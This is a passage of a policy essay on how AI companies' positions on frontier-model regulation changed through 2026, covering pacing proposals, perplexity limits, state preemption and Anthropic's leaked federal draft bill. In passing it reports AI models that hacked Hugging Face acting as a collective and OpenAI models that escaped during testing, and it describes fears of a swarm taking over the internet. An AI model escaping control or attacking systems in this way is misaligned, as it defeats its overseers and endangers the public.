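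An employee's influence inside a company is hard to verify because persuasion usually happens in private, and employees with valuable shares have a good reason to overestimate their own influence. Those who stay may also lose access to information. Woodruff remained at Livermore after his dispute over the X-ray laser and thought that people were keeping information from him.

A mass resignation would do the most harm to Anthropic, the developer that first asked for a way to pause, because the people most likely to leave are concentrated there. If everyone who had signed by the evening of 28 July resigned, Anthropic would lose about a tenth of its staff and OpenAI about a thirtieth. Anthropic's competitors could then hire some of the people it lost. The companies might be able to replace those who left, much as the missile-defence programme found engineers when thousands of physicists refused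 its money.

Employees might gain more influence by publicly threatening to resign together if their companies ignored a specific danger than by leaving one at a time or staying quietly. The 2026 signatories made no such threat. Such a threat may become less effective as AI does more of the companies' work. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Alex Cloud, a researcher there, wrote beneath the letter that he no longer wrote code himself and that AI development might reach a point where it needed almost no human input.

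## Whether the divisions among AI companies will last

A campaign that relies on an AI company's support needs that support to last at least until the legislature votes. Companies change positions easily, and some of the largest American AI companies have done so since the debate over frontier models began in 2023.

### Positions since 2023

| Company | 2023 | California bills, 2024–2025 | Late 2026 |
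|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked the Senate for testing and auditing of new models | Lukewarm approval of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 | Wants government to test frontier models and be able to block their release or training |
| OpenAI | Asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | Opposed SB 1047, sought an exemption before SB 53 | Wants federal testing, audits and agreed limits on capability; its policy agenda leaves open whether officials may block a model |
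| Google | Preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency | Opposed SB 1047, silent on SB 53 | Wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under federal supervision |
| Meta | Published the weights of its Llama 2 model | Opposed SB 1047, mildly approved SB 53 once it had passed | Rejects review before release, but offers officials early access to models in training |
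| Microsoft | Proposed licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them | Reportedly neutral on SB 1047, silent on SB 53 | Criticises the patchwork of rules; organised the July letter defending open-weight models |
| xAI | Elon Musk signed a letter seeking a six-month pause | Musk backed SB 1047; the company was silent on SB 53 | Musk welcomed Anthropic's call to slow down |

Much of the last column comes from *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, in which Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared policy statements from the five developers they considered most vocal. They left out xAI, and for Microsoft they had to rely mainly on its 2023 plan.

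OpenAI has changed its position on regulation the most. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency that could refuse permission for a model. The request carried little risk because Congress was not close to creating such an agency. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no licence, and by August 2026 it was asking California for stricter rules than those in SB 53. A company's general statements about regulation are therefore poor evidence of what it will do when a legislature is about to vote on a specific bill.

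Google, Anthropic and Meta have been more consistent, with Anthropic and Meta staying at opposite ends of the argument. But the argument has changed. In 2024 the companies mostly disputed whether a state should regulate catastrophic AI risk at all. By late 2026 they all accepted some role for the federal government but disagreed about whether it should be able to stop or delay a model.

### Whether government may block a model

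Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the models that hacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a fanatical collective. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

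By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that companies should halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now that researchers could learn from current models, he thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

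Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do for their supervisors. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

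According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he went further on 30 November and called for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He wanted the government to be able to block a model's commercial release, and also its training or use inside the company, under a defined procedure that guarded against arbitrary decisions. The power over internal work matters because OpenAI's models escaped during testing, before a regulator limited to blocking releases could have acted.

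Google's plan is less strict. Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, described it in June as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation. An independent organisation, with industry funding and federal oversight, would set standards for frontier models and check voluntary audits. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to this organisation that it had met the standards. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google presents this as certification rather than a power for officials to block a model at their discretion.

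The plan could be stronger than it sounds. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* cites as precedents the body that oversees the electricity grid, which can fine power companies, and the one that oversees stockbrokers, which can expel a broker from the business. If the AI body had similar powers, certification would be hard to distinguish from permission. But a reckless developer could decline audits if they stayed voluntary.

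Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any review before release. He argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposes instead that companies provide the government with partly trained models and technical staff. This would give officials earlier warning than a test at release, but they would have no power to act on what they found.

OpenAI's position is somewhere between Anthropic's and Meta's. It wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to become the government's main testing body, but does not say in its policy agenda whether the centre could halt a release. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman answered Amodei's September essay by backing independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing did not mean stopping. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace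 the Frontier?* that Musk had responded favourably too, but this commits Musk to no more than his 2023 call for a pause did.

### A limit that companies could measure

On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

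A limit has to be set in some unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (or fragment of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in eight, its loss would fall to about 2.08 and its perplexity to 8.

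Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to go below a common level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. He also published OpenAI's figures. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies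 could also game it, and a company that had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

One estimate of the size of this loophole comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, in which Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capability rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading closed models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they would, especially once a cap had forced companies to look for improvements elsewhere.

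Halving the speed would still be a large change. OpenAI and Anthropic, fierce competitors that had disagreed two years earlier about a much milder bill, were now arguing about how to measure a limit. But Pachocki's limits depend on each company keeping its word, and Amodei had written that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Anthropic was still asking for stronger enforcement than OpenAI was.

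### State laws and the price of a federal one

States worked on AI legislation while the companies debated pacing. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. Illinois followed with its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026, but it died in the state Senate after the Trump administration called it unfixable in a letter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator, so the bill's defeat evidently did not turn Republican voters against him.

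These laws gave the companies a reason to seek preemption from Congress, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and it would set standards for those evaluators.

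A developer that would normally fight a federal safety law may accept one that preempts a growing number of state laws. Campaigners could benefit if the federal law is stronger than the state laws it replaces. If it is weaker, they lose the state laws and may wait years for Congress to return to the subject.

The companies differ over federal preemption of state AI laws. In its published framework, Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law meets or exceeds the standards the company proposes. OpenAI favours what it calls reverse federalism, in which state laws act as a bridge to a national standard. The federal government would eventually handle national security and highly technical review, while states led on matters such as child safety and energy. Google has not taken an explicit position on preemption but seems willing to defer to the federal government on national security.

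None of these companies has said it wants different safety rules in fifty states, but it is unclear how much each would give up to get a single rule. A leak in October 2026 provided some evidence about Anthropic.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had spent two years asking for stronger regulation than its competitors would accept, and its chief executive had called for a slowdown a month earlier. The draft surprised many of Anthropic's allies.

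Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.

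To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The court would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

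The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expected self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audit. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the campaign group Encode, pointed out that the draft would not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model alone. Because the draft also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, he thought it would probably make an order to suspend a model harder to get than it already was.

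The word "imminent" was also a problem. Amodei had cited the Hugging Face hack as a reason to slow down, but he believed a catastrophic version was six to twelve months away. A judge could reasonably have found the danger serious but not imminent, and refused to act.

Hashim said the draft had good rules on companies' security and covered escapes and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did. But officials could not update its standards as models improved, and the states could no longer fill the gaps. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said anyone who wanted to override state safety laws should at least create a federal system that could evolve.

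Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics that weekend in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the draft translated Anthropic's existing framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that it left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on preemption so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that companies could shut a model down. But he added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not constrain regulation somewhere.

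He conceded less on blocking models. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but he thought halting a model was a substantial power and that the law should guard against its abuse. He defended the damage thresholds as copies of California's but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He thought the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, and he noted that under workplace safety law an official can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. He also pointed out that a company that circulates a draft is telling legislators what it would settle for, so a weak draft lowers what they think they can ask of the whole industry.

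Amodei's November essay went further than Cimino's reply. It also conflicted with the draft on each of the main disputed points, although the draft was only weeks old.

| | Anthropic's published framework | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Possibly assigned at random, to keep them independent | Certify themselves; the developer may pay them | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
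| Blocking a model | A new agency could block a release | Commerce must persuade a court | Government could block releases and internal training |
| State laws | Overridden only by an equal or stronger federal law | Several kinds of safety law overridden | Free to go further than federal law in most areas |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The draft would have done nearly the opposite to state laws on frontier AI.

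Cimino's explanation that the draft was only a translation does not fit well with the first column. A translation might have left out some of the framework's ideas, but this one replaced an agency's power to block models with a court's. Anthropic may have believed that nothing stronger could pass a Republican Congress, which would be a defensible judgement, but the company would still have been willing to give up in private what it was asking for in public.

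The later essay suggests that criticism from safety groups moved the company back toward its earlier position. If so, a restraint movement can hold a friendly company to its word, but it has to find out what the company is offering legislators, and this time it learned that from a leak. The company may also have shifted because Democrats won control of both houses of Congress between the leak and the essay, which made a stronger bill a more realistic request. And the essay set out principles, which are easier to strengthen than the text of a bill.

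### Wanting a rule and refusing to slow down alone

Amodei's critics often ask why he doesn't just slow down. A hypothetical market with two developers, A and B, shows why a company may sincerely want a rule for everyone but refuse to act alone.

If both companies race, they split a market worth $10 billion. If only one races, it takes $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. If both slow down, their products arrive later, the market shrinks to $8 billion, and each gets $4 billion. Suppose also that each company that races causes an expected loss of $2 billion to itself and another $2 billion to its competitor, through accidents, lawsuits or a public backlash. The table shows what remains for each company after these losses, in billions of dollars.

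| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A is better off racing whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each. A rule that bound them both would give them 4 each, and each could support it without contradicting itself.

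The result depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If the expected loss per racing company is *d*, each company gets 5 − 2*d* when both race, so it prefers the rule when *d* is above 0.5. Until *d* reaches 3, racing is still its best choice whatever the other company does. A company whose estimate is between 0.5 and 3 will therefore ask for a rule and keep racing until it gets one. A company whose estimate is below 0.5 will oppose the rule, and this may be roughly Zuckerberg's position. A company would slow down regardless of its competitor only when *d* is above 4.

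On this account, AI companies disagree partly about how large the danger is, and that kind of disagreement can end suddenly. A serious accident might raise all their estimates at once, much as the Hugging Face hack seems to have raised OpenAI's, and a year without accidents might lower them.

The model also explains why China comes up so often. An American law would bind A and B but not a Chinese developer. If that developer were close behind, both American companies could end up like the one that slows down alone. To deal with this, Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. If the controls failed, his argument for the domestic rules would be much weaker.

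Real companies can slow down by degrees. Lotz reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company will accept some disadvantage to slow down alone, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

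Market position also matters. A rule that slows every company equally benefits the leader by preserving its lead, much as a dominant firm can benefit from raising its rivals' costs. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for it to slow down, though he granted that Amodei's worry might be genuine. A better test of Amodei's sincerity would be whether Anthropic still wanted the rule after falling behind.

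### What keeps the companies apart

Much of the difference between the companies comes from a few people's convictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding purpose as showing that careful development is possible, so that competitors feel pressure to copy it. Zuckerberg wants superintelligence to reach individuals as quickly as possible. Their own policy staff are unlikely to change either man's mind.

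Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. New shareholders would therefore find it hard to make Anthropic drop its support for regulation. But the trust could also back such a change if its members came to think regulation was a mistake.

Staff and reputation push in the same direction. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. He is not a neutral source. If he is right, the companies should become more alike over time. But a company that recruits people by promising caution would lose some of them if it openly abandoned that promise.

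The most lasting cause of division may be that restraint would burden some companies more than others. Testing a model before release is a nuisance for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, but a much bigger problem for one that publishes the weights. A general slowdown would reduce chip makers' sales, whatever their executives believe. These differences come from what the companies sell, so they should last as long as the companies keep selling the same products.

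### What might bring them together

The stock market could still influence Anthropic even if shareholders cannot choose most of its directors. Before the listing, the company was preparing to tell investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, and it had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Employees hold shares and the company needs money for computing, so if a promise to slow down caused the share price to fall, Anthropic would find it harder to recruit staff and raise money.

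Government retaliation may be a stronger pressure. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz wrote that officials had also shown, with Anthropic's Fable 5, that they could take down a model without any formal procedure, and that doing so had damaged relations with American allies. Hashim read the leaked draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it.

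This puts Anthropic in a difficult position, because it is asking for a power that officials might use against it first. Requiring a court order is a sensible protection against an administration with a grudge, but it would seriously delay the response to a dangerous model that had already escaped. Amodei's November proposal tries to provide the protection without the delay by relying on a defined administrative process. How well that worked would depend on details he has not yet turned into a bill.

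Competition has so far discouraged each company from slowing down alone, but it has also given those that fear the danger a reason to ask for a common rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer as a result, and they now differ mostly over who should enforce a limit. Either could adopt the other's position within a year. Anthropic and Meta are much further apart over whether government may block a model, and three years of argument have barely narrowed that gap.

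The companies all want a single federal rule, and that is more likely to unite them than any of these pressures, though campaigners may not like the result. Democrats are likely to press for AI regulation when they take over Congress in January 2027. One political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Another thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. As long as a veto seems likely, each company can keep its own position, because no bill is close to becoming law and forcing it to choose.

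A bill would probably have to preempt state laws to get enough Republican votes to become law. In return for relief from several of those state laws, Google and OpenAI might accept more testing than they wanted, and Anthropic might accept a weaker power to block models than Amodei has asked for. Anthropic's October draft suggests that the company would at least consider such a deal.
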